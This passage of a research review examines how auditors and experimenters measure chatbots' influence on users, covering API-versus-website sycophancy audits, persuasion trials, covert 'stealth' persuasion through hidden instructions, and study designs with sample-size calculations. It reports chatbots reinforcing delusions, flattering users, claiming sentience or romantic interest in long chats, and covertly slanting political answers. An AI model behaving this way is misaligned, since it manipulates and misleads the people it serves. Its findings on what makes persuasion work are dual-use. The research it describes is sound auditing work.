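| All harmful behaviour, website | 7.40 | 2.26 | 5.14 |
| Reinforcing delusions, API | 6.59 | 1.02 | 5.57 |
| Reinforcing delusions, website | 3.57 | 1.06 | 2.51 |
| All protective behaviour, API | 0.29 | 5.05 | −4.76 |
| All protective behaviour, website | 2.39 | 3.22 | −0.83 |

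ChatGPT-5 was less harmful through both routes, so the audit's main conclusion holds. But the difference between the models was half as large on the website as through the other route. Based on the published standard errors, this change is about 2.6 standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be chance, even with only 14 scenarios.

ChatGPT-5 had a large advantage in protective behaviour when tested through the API, but on the website its advantage was 0.83 with a standard error of about 1, too uncertain to show that it was any better. An auditor would have had good reason to trust the API results, because OpenAI described these API models as the ones used in ChatGPT.

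ChatGPT-4o behaved better on its website than through the API, but most systems in the sycophancy test behaved worse on their websites. Auditors therefore can't correct API results by assuming that chatbots always behave better, or always behave worse, on their websites.

The date of the test mattered even more than whether it used the API or the website. In August 2025, a test of ChatGPT-5 through the same API found about ten times as much harmful as protective behaviour. By early October, protective behaviour was more common. Wang, Baumann and colleagues sent both versions of a prompt within seconds of each other, which keeps such updates from being mistaken for effects of the website.

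Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they had not checked their simulated user against real conversations. In one conversation, the simulated user wrote that it was in an ambulance and then in hospital, but kept chatting. The researchers had instructed it never to end the conversation, so the audit could not show when a real person would have stopped. They also used temporary chats, which kept the conversations independent but excluded any effect of memory.

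Twenty exchanges may also be too few to show what happens in long conversations. ChatGPT-4o initially reinforced delusions much more through the API than on the website, but this gap closed after about 15 exchanges. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the real conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Messages in which the chatbot described itself as sentient, and messages declaring romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or long conversations may make them more likely. If long conversations produce them, a 20-exchange audit will understate how often the heaviest users receive them.

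## Randomised experiments on chatbots and beliefs

Researchers usually measure how a chatbot conversation affects people's views by asking participants for their opinions, assigning them at random to different chatbots or topics, and asking again afterwards. In most of these experiments, the researchers told the chatbot to change people's minds. A few tested chatbots without that instruction, which are closer to the assistants most people use.

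### Chatbots told to persuade

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had people discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell and was still lower two months later. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that, across nine later trials, such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues used the method to reduce election denial in *Dialogues on Democracy*. Costello and colleagues showed in 2026 that AI models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

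*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on 707 ordinary political issues. Its three experiments included 76,977 British adults from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Compared with control groups that had no persuasive conversation, the average combination of model and instructions moved people 9.4 points towards that position. The average was 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

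Opinions about presidential candidates moved less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI model argued for Kamala Harris with some Americans and for Donald Trump with others. The experiment included 2,306 people in August and September 2024, according to 404 Media's *Scientists are increasingly worried AI will sway elections*. Support for the model's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, as Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Voters had probably heard far less about the measure than about Trump.

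Two other teams also followed up with participants. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower fees that state colleges charge local students. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models were more persuasive than both champion debaters and professional canvassers.

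| Experiment | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% left after one month (GPT-4o only) |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | Models argued for opposing candidates | 2 to 3 points out of 100 | About a third left after one month |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues, first experiment | An unrelated video | 0.36 points on a five-point scale | 0.21 points after five weeks |
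| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues | A non-political chat | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

All four effects had shrunk by follow-up, though the table can't be used to rank the chatbots because the issues and scales differ. The last row has the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people rated the same issues again. About 85% of the effect had gone, but the rest was still distinguishable from zero (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3 points), which makes it unlikely that participants had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear.

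In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a three-minute video of a teacher was as persuasive as the chatbot, both immediately and five weeks later.

### Facts persuade more than personal details

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also randomised the models' instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

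In the 2026 experiments, the average number of checkable claims per conversation explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of AI and human persuaders. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write at a human's speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. An audit might therefore predict persuasion better by counting factual claims in favour of one side than by counting rhetorical techniques. The researchers did not vary the number of claims alone, so something else about the shorter, slower messages could have made them less persuasive.

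Researchers disagree about how much the conversation itself adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than generic ones.

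Persuasiveness can also differ between versions of the same model. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. An effect measured on last year's chatbot may therefore not hold for the one an auditor tests today, even if both have the same name.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

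People who ask a chatbot about a historical event usually want information, and the chatbot has no instruction to change their politics. *AI's hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes an experiment on the summaries that popular chatbots write in reply to such questions. Reading the summaries influenced people's social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the shifts were subtle and occurred even when the summaries were accurate. Two accurate summaries of a strike can emphasise different things, such as the workers' pay or the damage to shops. An audit that checks only for errors, as most audits of election answers do, would miss this difference.

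*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested framing more directly. The researchers asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending, with help from either a neutral chatbot or one of two that framed the subject in terms of particular values. The value-framed chatbots significantly changed people's budget choices compared with the neutral one. The neutral chatbot makes this a good test of framing, but the study covered only one policy and used frames the researchers had designed.

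PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which researchers secretly gave chatbots a political identity by adding an instruction to every message, such as to respond as a "radical left U.S. Democrat". The chatbots significantly influenced people's opinions. But the researchers had chosen obscure topics, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, because few participants would already have strong views on them. The same chatbots might have had much less effect on opinions about abortion.

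Text that people write with a model's help may also influence them. Poungpeth and colleagues cite Jakesch and colleagues' (2023) study of writing suggestions as earlier evidence that a model can change beliefs without being instructed to persuade.

A chatbot can also be instructed to favour one side while the user simply discusses a subject. Velez and colleagues paid 2,922 people to talk about social media with a chatbot that presented it either positively or in a balanced way. The positive version made attitudes towards social media more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

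These experiments show that chatbots can influence people's beliefs without anyone intending it. Unintended influence is harder to audit because nobody has specified which way the chatbot should push. An auditor has to decide what a balanced answer would contain before measuring how far the chatbot's answer departs from it.

### Five days with a personalised chatbot

These effects all came from one conversation or a short task, but many people return to the same chatbot every day. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, followed 992 people who discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set a topic each day, such as personal boundaries or how people show affection.

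Participants were randomly assigned to one of three versions: one with no personal information, one with summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one with a profile based on a long survey the person had filled in beforehand.

With each session, participants felt closer to the chatbot and rated it more competent and useful. Personalisation made no significant difference to these trends. After the five days, people in all three groups also found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and to tell them intimate things.

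Everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so these changes over time have no randomised comparison. Familiarity with the chatbot may have caused them, but people may also answer differently the fifth time they see the same questions. The analysis included only people who completed all five sessions, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to drop out.

The differences between the three versions are causal. After the first session, people with a personalised chatbot were less inclined to follow its advice, by 0.35 sd in the memory group and 0.41 sd in the survey group. The memory version had no stored information about users at that point, so personal information cannot explain the result in that group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the extra personalisation instructions may explain it. The gap had narrowed by the last session.

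At the end of the study, people in both personalised groups were less likely than the control group to agree that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable. In a separate task, personalisation did not make people accept more of the AI's impossible suggestions. These results count against the assumption that a chatbot automatically gains more influence over users when it knows more about them.

The study measured several things close to trust, such as perceived competence and willingness to take advice. It tracked beliefs about chatbots and advice, not about politics or disputed facts, so it can't show whether someone who feels closer to a chatbot on the fifth day is also easier to persuade.

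### What paid conversations leave out

These experiments measured real changes in belief, but the researchers usually chose the topic, wrote the chatbot's instructions and paid people to talk to it. In the experiment on presidential candidates, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025).

Participants in the 2025 experiments in Britain could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes, so they did not seem reluctant. However, they had already chosen to take part in a paid study, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues doubt that people would hold such demanding political discussions with an AI in everyday life.

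Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues suggest that such conversations are uncommon. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Broader discussion of politics, public policy and social issues made up about 5.75%.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to find out how many people a persuasive chatbot could attract. They placed an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to one. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers then extended this rate to 130 million American adults and multiplied it by the five-percentage-point effect that remained five weeks after their survey experiment:

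130 million × (73 / 8,253) × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

The response rate came from real users of Meta's platforms, but the effect came from paid survey participants, who seemed from their transcripts to be more willing to engage with the chatbot. The researchers discounted the survey effect of the campaign videos they used as a comparison. They asked 12 experts how much of a survey effect would carry over to real YouTube advertisements, and used the lowest answer, 1%, rather than the median, 14%. They did not discount the chatbot's effect. Applying the 14% figure to it would reduce the estimate from 57,000 votes to about 8,000.

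### Multiplying an audit's frequency by an experiment's effect

The same shortcut is tempting for chatbot audits. If an audit shows how often a chatbot slants its answers, and an experiment shows how much a slanted answer changes opinions, the product seems to give the chatbot's influence. Let f be the share of users who receive a certain kind of message, and e the effect that an experiment found for such a message. The shortcut estimates the average effect on all users as

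T ≈ f × e

The correct value, provided that the messages affect only the people who receive them, is

T = f × e*

where e* is the average effect on the users who actually receive the messages, compared with what they would otherwise have read. The shortcut works if e equals e* and the audit's frequency is a good estimate of f.

For factual answers, an audit and an experiment together can give a rough estimate of how many people a chatbot misinforms. About 6% of the English answers in the ten-state voting audit were inaccurate. Suppose an experiment showed those inaccurate answers to voters who had asked the same questions, and 80% believed them (an invented figure). About 0.06 × 0.80 = 4.8% of the people who ask such questions would then end up with a false belief. The calculation is reasonable because the experiment uses the audit's own replies, people may need to ask only once, and what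 matters is their belief when they act on the answer. It still assumes that the auditors' questions resemble those of real voters, and it covers only people who ask.

One audit found persuasive techniques in 99.96% of chatbot replies, but multiplying that share by the experiment's 9.4-point effect would wrongly imply that chatbots move almost everyone's opinion by 9.4 points. The experiment measured the effect of a whole conversation in which a model argued for one political position. The audit counted ordinary explanations and words of encouragement as persuasive techniques, and these don't all push users toward the same opinion.

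### A direct test of the shortcut

The shortcut can be compared with an effect measured in an experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks.

In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, people in one of these groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in a typical survey experiment, while the others talked about autumn.

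The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (95% interval 0.31 to 0.41), compared with 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) for eight weeks of stealth persuasion.

The stealth chatbot had few opportunities to argue about basic income. It mentioned the subject in about 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had chosen one related to jobs and money and were paying people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, which raised the share to 60%. Assignment to the stealth group made people 51 percentage points more likely to receive at least one argument for the chatbot's assigned side.

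Someone who knew these frequencies but not the final result could have made several predictions.

| Frequency | Effect of one persuasive conversation | Predicted average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% of conversations | 0.36 sd, open conversation in the same study | 0.012 sd |
| 51% of people | 0.36 sd, open conversation in the same study | 0.18 sd |
| 51% of people | 0.56 sd, DeepSeek V3.2 in a separate paid survey | 0.29 sd |
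| 51% of people | 0.82 sd, Claude Sonnet 5 in the same paid survey | 0.42 sd |
| **Measured effect** | | **0.034 sd** |

The first prediction is about a third of the measured effect, and the others are 5 to 12 times too large. The first uses a share of conversations where it needs a share of people. Someone who has a hundred conversations can easily encounter a subject that comes up in only 3.4% of conversations. Chatbot audits usually report shares of replies or conversations, and converting these into shares of people requires knowing how often each person uses the chatbot and for what.

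Predictions based on the share of people fail for another reason, which is an error in the effect. The frequencies came from the platform's own records, so a better audit would not have helped. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an e* of about 0.07 sd, roughly a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

The messages contained a median of 54 words about basic income in a stealth conversation and 212 in the open one. If persuasion were proportional to word count, a stealth conversation would have an effect of 0.36 × 54 / 212 = 0.09 sd. The predicted average would then be 0.05 sd, well within the margin of error of the measured effect. However, this agreement may be luck, because more exposure did not produce more persuasion. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot. The third with the most predicted openings had an average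 of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their attitudes did not change more.

Time also explains part of the difference. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 sd, twice the overall figure but well below 0.36. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group.

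### Choice of topic

People who bring up politics with a chatbot are not a random sample of its users. Velez and colleagues expect them to be more politically engaged, with opinions that are harder to change. If so, the people with the most exposure would respond least, and multiplying average exposure by average response would overestimate the effect. But people who ask a chatbot how to vote may be undecided, and so easier to persuade. An experiment that assigns the topic to everyone can't show which pattern is more common.

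The control group's topic also affects the comparison. In the stealth experiment, the control group ended by talking about autumn. But without a chatbot, someone who wanted to ask about basic income would probably have searched the web or asked a friend, and might have changed their mind anyway.

### Trust

The same words may be less persuasive if people think the chatbot is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive to participants who had first read that its training data favoured sources sympathetic to the other party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some participants were randomly assigned to see a general warning before an AI tried to change their views,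 and the warning helped to protect them. Merely knowing that they are talking to an AI seems to matter much less, since the immigration chatbot had the same immediate effect whether it identified itself as an AI or as a human.

A slanted chatbot can also lose users. People in the stealth group rated their chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they used it about as much during the study. If a company made its chatbot argue more forcefully, each message might become more persuasive while fewer people kept using the chatbot. An auditor who multiplied today's number of users by the effect of the more forceful messages would miss that drop in users.

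Trust might also increase the effect. The stealth chatbot moved people who already trusted the platform by 0.060 sd and those who did not by 0.021 sd, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Repeated use

Adding up the effects of many conversations quickly produces absurd results. Twelve monthly conversations with an effect of 9.4 points each would add up to 113 points on a 100-point scale. If only 40% of any change survived from one month to the next, roughly what the 2025 experiments found after one month for GPT-4o, the total would level off at

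9.4 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 15.7 points

just after the latest conversation. Even this assumes that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first. People may tire of the same arguments, or they may come to rely on the chatbot and question it less.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as users came to trust them. The stealth experiment provides some evidence against this. Participants' average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the persuasion began. Weekly surveys over the next eight weeks showed no sign that the chatbot's influence was growing. But most people in the stealth group encountered the subject only a few times, if at all, so the experiment barely tested what happens to someone who discusses politics with the same chatbot every day.

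## Audit designs that outside researchers can run with consenting users

Outside researchers can study a chatbot's replies and its users together without the company's cooperation, as the feed experiment on X did for a recommender. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposed the name "sociotechnical audit" for this kind of work. It combines an algorithm audit, in which researchers vary a system's inputs and record its outputs, with a user audit, in which they vary what people receive and record how people respond. Sock-puppet audits include only the algorithm audit. Most experiments on chatbot persuasion are user audits alone, since the researchers write the chatbot's instructions themselves.

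Three designs could measure both users' exposure to chatbot replies and the influence of those replies. Researchers could replay real questions and randomise which replies people read, alter the chatbots people already use, or pay people to start or stop using one. A fourth design, the calibrated audit, measures only exposure, but it uses real users to correct what sock puppets get wrong.

### Replaying real questions

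In a replay experiment, volunteers donate questions they have asked a chatbot, and the researchers remove names and other private details. The researchers put each question to the chatbots they are auditing several times, because replies vary, and through the public websites, because an API may give different answers. They then recruit readers, ask for their views on the subject, show each reader one reply chosen at random, and ask for their views again straight afterwards and some weeks later.

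For a question q and two chatbots a₁ and a₀, the estimand is

E[Bᵢ(q, a₁) − Bᵢ(q, a₀)]

where Bᵢ(q, a₁) is what reader i believes after reading a reply from a₁ to q. The average runs over readers, donated questions and the replies each chatbot gives. The alternative, a₀, could also be a page of search results.

This design avoids one problem with multiplying how often an audit finds slant by the effect measured in an experiment. If a chatbot slants 6% of its replies, about 6% of the readers assigned to it will read a slanted one, so the average effect already reflects how often the slant occurs. Readers also see the chatbot's own replies instead of messages written for an experiment.

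The key assumption is that readers respond to a reply as the person who asked would, which is doubtful for personal questions. A woman who asks whether a vaccine affects fertility may be trying to get pregnant, and the answer matters more to her than to someone paid to read it. Assigning questions at random also breaks the link between what people ask and how easily a reply persuades them. Researchers could preserve some of that link by letting readers choose a question that interests them and then randomising the reply.

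A replay experiment needs many questions as well as many readers. Suppose the difference between two chatbots' effects varies across questions with a spread of 0.2 sd (an invented figure). With 20 questions, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 0.2/√20 = 0.045 sd, however many people read the replies. With 400 questions, it adds 0.01 sd.

Even a large replay experiment would miss follow-up questions, the trust people build in their own chatbot, and the effects of repeated use. It works best for factual questions, such as how to register to vote, where people may ask once and act on the answer.

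Researchers have run parts of this design separately. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of 437 conversations in which their chatbot had brought up basic income. They had a model answer each message again with an instruction to persuade openly. A reward model, an AI that predicts which replies users will prefer, scored the original reply higher in 67% of pairs. This is evidence about which replies people would like, but no person read them and reported a belief. In the experiment on chatbots' summaries of historical events, people read the text and then gave their opinions. A full replay experiment would combine the two methods.

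### Altering the chatbots people already use

In a live experiment, participants use a chatbot for whatever they like while software changes one thing about it for a randomly chosen group. The software might change which model answers, whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, or what instructions it follows. The researchers survey everyone's beliefs before the change, at the end of the study and several months later.

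The precedent comes from online advertising. Lam and colleagues built a browser extension called Intervenr, and 244 people completed a two-week study with it. In the first week, the extension recorded the adverts people received. In the second, it replaced each person's adverts with those of a randomly chosen partner, which removed the personal targeting but kept the adverts realistic. People's interest in the adverts they saw fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale. But their interest in the partner's adverts was 16.9% higher after a week of seeing them than before. Lam and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent success of targeting may come from repetition.

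The evidence for that suggestion is weak, because the extension swapped everyone's adverts in the second week. Without a group that kept its own adverts, the researchers could not separate the effect of repetition from the effect of answering a similar survey twice. Their overall statistical model also showed no significant difference in interest between the two weeks. A chatbot study should still begin by observing what people ordinarily receive, but it should leave the chatbot unchanged throughout for a randomly chosen group.

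Researchers can alter consenting users' chatbot conversations with a browser extension or a wrapper. A browser extension works on the chatbot's own website, where it can add an instruction to a message, switch off memory or edit a reply on the screen. A wrapper is a separate site or app that passes users' messages to a model through an API. It gives researchers more control, but users are no longer using the product under audit, which has its own hidden instructions and filters.

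Extensions can already monitor real conversations. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested one for two weeks with 45 frequent chatbot users. After each reply, the extension sent the latest exchange and some of the earlier conversation to another AI model, which checked for 14 kinds of problem, including overconfidence and flattery. If the model found any, the extension displayed a warning. Nearly all the participants said they had become more aware of possible harms, but this did not necessarily change their behaviour. The extension did not alter the replies themselves, which a live experiment would have to do for some users.

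Velez and colleagues came closest to a full live experiment on political beliefs, using a wrapper. They let participants import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used, so the new chatbot would feel familiar. They paid participants to use it regularly, so their use was not entirely natural. Akbulut and colleagues randomised memory, but for only five days and on topics the researchers had set.

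A live experiment comparing the usual chatbot (a₁) with the altered one (a₀) estimates T, the effect on belief, for people who agree to take part. This requires that the software change nothing else that matters. If an extension delayed every reply by ten seconds, people might use the chatbot less, and the researchers could mistake the effect of lower use for an effect of the new instructions.

The experiment also assumes that participants do not use the unaltered chatbot elsewhere. Intervenr worked only on desktop computers, and even there it typically caught about 80% of the adverts on a page. If participants had a third of their chatbot conversations on a phone that the extension could not reach, the experiment would create only about two-thirds of the difference it was meant to create. It would also leave out people who refuse to let researchers see their conversations, and they may be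 the ones who confide most in a chatbot.

Researchers can limit the risk to participants by making a chatbot more balanced rather than more slanted. For example, an extension could tell the treatment group's chatbot to give the strongest arguments on each side, while the control group keeps the usual chatbot. Neither group would see more slant than before. The difference between the groups would show how the usual chatbot influences people compared with a balanced one.

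Surveys months later are important because early effects can fade slowly. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up four weeks after their final survey, but they dropped it because the effect of stealth persuasion was small. Their earlier test, in which a chatbot presented social media favourably, had a longer follow-up. The effect fell from 0.17 to 0.10 sd in the first three weeks, then was between 0.06 and 0.08 sd over the next several surveys. After about nine weeks it was 0.03 sd, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If they had stopped at three weeks, they would have reported that more than half of the effect lasted.

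### Paying people to use a chatbot or give it up

An encouragement design randomly assigns people an incentive to use or avoid a product, but leaves the choice to them. Researchers might give a random group free access to a paid chatbot, or pay a random group to stay away from chatbots, and then give everyone the same belief surveys. They don't have to alter the chatbot or read anyone's conversations.

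The main estimand is the intention-to-treat effect on belief. Researchers can also estimate the effect on people whose use depended on the incentive:

effect of use = difference in average belief / difference in the share of people using the chatbot

Suppose a free subscription raises the share of people who use a chatbot from 40% to 70% and moves average belief by 0.03 standard deviations (sd). The average effect on people who used it because of the offer is then 0.03/0.30 = 0.1 sd. This calculation assumes that the offer affects beliefs only through use and does not make anyone use the chatbot less. The result does not apply to people who would have used the chatbot anyway, who probably include many of the heaviest users.

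*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment of this type in healthcare. The researchers randomised patients' access to a chatbot, measured the effect of having access, and estimated the effect of using it. They also checked for spillovers, in case doctors who had met patients with chatbot access began to treat other patients differently, and found no difference in clinical outcomes for patients without access. A study of beliefs would need a similar check, because people may pass on a chatbot's claims to friends in the control group.

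In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested paying people to give up AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned 306 to abstain for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

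The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and people reported more in-person contact. The researchers did not measure political or factual beliefs, but they could have done so with the same procedure.

Their study also shows how payment and dropout can complicate the results. The 14-day group could earn $80 for abstaining and the one-day group $5.71, and the extra money may have affected how people felt. The final survey was completed by 85.9% of the 14-day group and 74.3% of the one-day group. In the worst case, if the extra people who stayed were all the least lonely, they alone would lower their group's average loneliness by about 0.25 sd, more than the measured effect. This is unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for who had dropped out. But a belief study looking for an effect of 0.1 sd would face the same problem.

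The experiment also excluded people who would not give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who relies on a chatbot at work might want far more.

People who give up chatbots look for answers elsewhere. When the 14-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In a study of beliefs, the alternative a₀ would therefore be life without AI assistants, including whatever people used in their place. This comparison is useful for studying how chatbots as a whole affect public opinion, but it cannot show which replies caused the effect or whether one company's chatbot is more slanted than another's. To compare two companies' chatbots, researchers could randomly assign participants free access to one or the other.

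### How many people these experiments need

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations between two equal groups, using a 5% significance test. They need

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,570 people per group.

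If the 0.1 sd is the effect of using a chatbot, and encouragement changes use by only 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.03 sd. The sample needed rises by a factor of 1/0.3², or about 11, to roughly 17,400 users per group.

Researchers can reduce these numbers by asking about the same beliefs several times before the experiment starts. If the earlier answers predict a share R² of the variation in the final ones, the number needed falls to (1 − R²) times its original value. The last column of the table assumes an R² of 0.75.

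| Experiment | Difference between groups | People per group | With earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the assigned chatbot, effect of 0.1 sd | 0.100 sd | 1,570 | 390 |
| Incentive changes use by 75 points | 0.075 sd | 2,800 | 700 |
| Incentive changes use by 30 points | 0.030 sd | 17,400 | 4,400 |
| Effect as small as eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 sd | 13,600 | 3,400 |

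The 75-point row is roughly what researchers might achieve by paying users to give up AI. In the 14-day group, 81% of those who finished the study complied fully, while the other group gave up AI for only one day.

For political attitudes, adjusting for people's earlier answers can realistically reduce the required sample by three quarters. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income. With about 2,570 people in the comparison, their standard error was 0.018 sd, compared with roughly 0.04 sd without any adjustment. That improvement is equivalent to at least quadrupling the sample. Earlier answers would help less when people have not yet formed a view, such as on a candidate they have never heard of.

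The table counts people who complete the final survey. If only 81% do so, as in the stealth experiment, researchers have to start with about 1,940 people per group to finish with 1,570.

Recruitment may be the harder limit. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to obtain the 3,160 people they randomised. At that rate, an experiment with 17,400 people in each of two groups would require about 55 million invitations, more than four times the number of voters with an email address on file in the three states where they recruited. Researchers could recruit faster through a paid survey site, but its members may use chatbots differently from the public.

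### Calibrating sock puppets against real users

A calibrated audit combines many cheap sock puppets with a small sample of real users, who cost more to study but show what people actually receive.

The researchers recruit a random sample of users and build a puppet to match each one, with the same stated age and location, the same opening questions and, where possible, the same stored memories. Each person and the matching puppet use the chatbot at about the same time, so that any update affects both. The researchers also run a much larger set of puppets, built in the same way from profiles that represent all users.

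The estimand is the average exposure of real users, such as the share of their replies that favour one side. If Pⱼ is the result for puppet j in the large set of N, Hᵢ is what person i received, and Pᵢ is what that person's puppet received, then

estimate = (1/N) Σ Pⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Pᵢ)

The first term is the average over the many puppets. The second is the average difference between the n people and their own puppets. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator.

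In an invented example, 30% of the replies to 10,000 puppets favour one side. In a matched sample of 400 people and their puppets, 22% of the replies to the people favour that side, compared with 32% of the replies to their puppets. The puppets overstate the slant by 10 points, so the calibrated estimate is 30 − 10 = 20%.

The estimate is lower than the 400 people's own rate of 22% because their puppets got 32%, while the large set of puppets got 30%. The sample happened to include slightly too many people whose profiles attract slanted replies, and the large set corrects for this.

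The puppets make the estimate more precise only if their results predict differences between people. Suppose the share of slanted replies has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among people and among puppets. The table shows the standard error of the calibrated estimate and how many people an audit without puppets would need to match it.

| Correlation between people and their puppets | Standard error | Equivalent number of people without puppets |
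|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.66 points | 909 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 points | 385 |
| 0.3 | 1.20 points | 278 |

With a correlation of 0.8, the puppets more than double the value of the 400 people. With 0.3, the auditor would do better to ignore the puppets and average the people's results, which would have a standard error of 1 point. (A more refined version gives the puppets less weight when they predict poorly, which avoids this loss.)

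Wang and colleagues came close to this design when they had 800 people paste questions into their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts. They recommend that other researchers use their method and data to calibrate sock puppets. But they compared whole groups and did not build a puppet for each participant. If an auditor uses the same unmatched puppets in both terms of the formula, the puppet results cancel out and leave only the human average. To gain anything from the puppets, the auditor has to match a small set of them to participants and also run a larger set.

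The design could also improve audits of recommenders. For example, a matched sample of real X users would show how much GPT-4o's way of engaging with posts affected the amplification that Morosini and colleagues measured.

A calibrated audit assumes that the average difference between people and their puppets is the same in the matched sample as it would be among everyone else. This could fail if people with the most intimate conversations refuse to take part. It could also fail if an auditor measures the difference once and then runs only puppets every month, because a change to the chatbot's memory could alter what people receive without affecting new puppet accounts. The auditor would have to repeat the human sample periodically and calibrate each chatbot separately.

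Calibration corrects the estimate of exposure but does not measure the effect on beliefs. Surveying the 400 people in the example would not reveal that effect either, because nobody randomised which replies they received. Those who got the most slanted replies may have asked the most slanted questions.

### Consent, debriefing and demand effects

Participants may behave differently when they know that researchers are testing whether a chatbot influences them. Velez and colleagues told people before they joined that they might encounter persuasive information, but the chatbot had a confidential instruction about basic income. All the groups received the same warning, so the warning cannot explain the difference between them, but it may have made everyone more alert. If so, the result understates the effect on people who are not warned.

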